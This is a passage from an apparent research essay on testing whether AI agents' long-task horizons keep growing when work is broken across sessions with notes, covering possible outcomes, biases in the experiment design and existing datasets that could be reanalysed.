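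The shape of a trend is harder to establish than its average slope. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to METR's single-run data, including one that levels off, and all four fitted about equally well. The curve with a constant doubling time gave an estimate of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), but the data did not establish that the doubling time was constant. Distinguishing slow growth from a plateau would be even harder with a new series of only five or six models.

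### What each result would mean

The table uses an agent whose single-run horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months. Its multi-session horizon starts at 25 hours in every row except the last. The plateau assumes four-hour sessions and a constant 5% loss at each handoff.

| Result | Multi-session horizon now | After 11 months | After 22 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal slopes at a lower level | 25 hours | 200 hours | 1,600 hours |
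| Slower slope, doubling every 7 months | 25 hours | 73 hours | 212 hours |
| Plateau | 25 hours | 50 hours | 57 hours |
| No gap | 40 hours | 320 hours | 2,560 hours |

If the slopes were equal, the forecast would be right about the growth rate, and work that depends on notes would trail the benchmark by a constant delay, about two and a half months in this example.

If the slope were slower, the forecast would fail even though agents kept improving at multi-day work. The other conditions would help explain why. If expert notes restored the slope, the problem would be the agents' note-writing. If even continuous runs improved more slowly on projects with many remarks and rejected options than on other projects of the same length, the problem would be the length premise, since those agents never lose their record.

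A plateau would mean that further progress on single runs hardly helps until handoffs become more reliable or sessions get longer. After 11 months, however, 50 hours and 73 hours are too close to tell apart with the usual errors. The difference would take nearly two years to become obvious, and by then the single-run horizon in the example would be more than a working year. A quicker test is to add breaks to tasks of fixed length and check whether q improves from one generation to the next.

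Finding no gap would support the forecast only if the tasks needed notes. If agents without notes also matched the continuous run, the files must have contained everything the next session needed. The translation project could easily give this result, and we could infer little from it about the clinic's system.

### Ways the comparison could mislead

Breaks are easiest at natural stopping points, such as after a finished feature. *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026) lets agents decide when to clear their context, after saving their plan and progress. This may be a good way to build an agent, but a test that placed breaks this way would understate the loss when a session ends in the middle of a change. Breaks at random points would avoid that bias, and comparing them with additional runs that break at natural stopping points would show how much the timing matters.

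The scaffold can also favour one condition. A team that has spent months improving long runs and an afternoon on the notes file will find that breaks hurt performance. Each condition should get the same amount of tuning, on tasks outside the experiment. Agents should also be told in advance whether to expect breaks, because that affects what they write down. In one condition of *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, the system kept an agent's variables after a turn that hit the limit on tool calls, but a status message still described them as cleared. Such a message could lead an agent not to use information it still has.

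Unfinished files can unintentionally include a correct solution, as about a third of the repositories did in KC and Budathoki's experiment. Those repositories need separate treatment. Deleting everything useful from the files would be unrealistic, since real projects keep their code. The no-notes condition shows how much the files alone help.

Another problem is that larger context windows may make breaks unnecessary. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) argues that they only delay the end of a session, because a whole project is longer than any context. But if agents in 2027 can work for 40 hours without a break, forcing one every four hours would measure a loss that they would seldom suffer in practice. The experiment therefore needs sessions of fixed length, to track q, and sessions as long as each model can manage, to estimate its actual multi-session horizon.

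Even the continuous run may be interrupted. *ResearchGym* (2026), a benchmark of AI research tasks, found that runs of 12 to 24 hours inevitably hit network failures, usage limits or crashes. One agent resumed with the complete conversation. For another, the scaffold pasted the earlier transcript into a new session, truncated to 140,000 characters if necessary, which amounts to a handoff. A week-long control run would have to restore the complete record after every interruption.

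Timing people on the tasks is the largest expense. If four people attempted each of 140 tasks and took 40 hours each time, the attempts would total 22,400 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work for one person. Researchers can compare the conditions without human times because the tasks are the same in each. They need human times only to express the results as horizons. Nguyen and Fithian's method estimates ability and difficulty mainly from the agents' successes and failures, so it could track the gap between conditions on a scale of ability. Researchers could then time people on a sample of the tasks to convert that scale into hours.

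### Data that could be analysed now

METR publishes its analysis code and run data, which include repeated runs of the same task and record whether each task's length was measured by timing people or estimated. Researchers could use the data to estimate how strongly outcomes on the longest tasks are correlated, and therefore how many tasks a matched experiment would need. They could also add a term for breaks to Nguyen and Fithian's model and let that term vary with the AI model's release date.

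METR could add the number of compactions in each run. A simple comparison of compacted and uncompacted runs would be unfair, because struggling agents tend to run longer and so need more compaction. Rerunning some tasks with an artificially small context window would be more informative.

OpenAI's records of human interventions cover real work over several months of progress. The classifier that judges success could also label each intervention as a reminder of a fact the agent had seen earlier or a correction of a mistake it made while the relevant fact was in its context. If reminders declined as quickly as corrections between March and October, on tasks of similar length, that would support the handoff premise. Researchers may have learned to write fuller instructions over that period, so the comparison would need to control for their initial instructions.

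Memory tests are the easiest to repeat. In November, *Leto* (2026) reran MemoryArena to compare newer memory systems. The best of them, also called Leto, completed 18.33% of the task chains. The benefit over having no memory grew along a chain, from 1.3 percentage points at the first purchase to 7.3 at the sixth in shopping, and from zero at the first question to about 14 at the eighth in search. This suggests that notes matter more as a project goes on. To measure a trend, however, researchers would have to test different models with the same memory system, and also run each model with the full record for comparison.

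Simulated businesses could also be used, with little new work, to test how the number of breaks affects performance. If CEO-Bench deleted the agent's record every two or four simulated weeks instead of every week, the number of breaks would fall from about 70 to about 35 or 17, while the company, the length of the simulation and the notes file stayed the same. Running several generations of models at each setting would show whether newer models lose less at each break.
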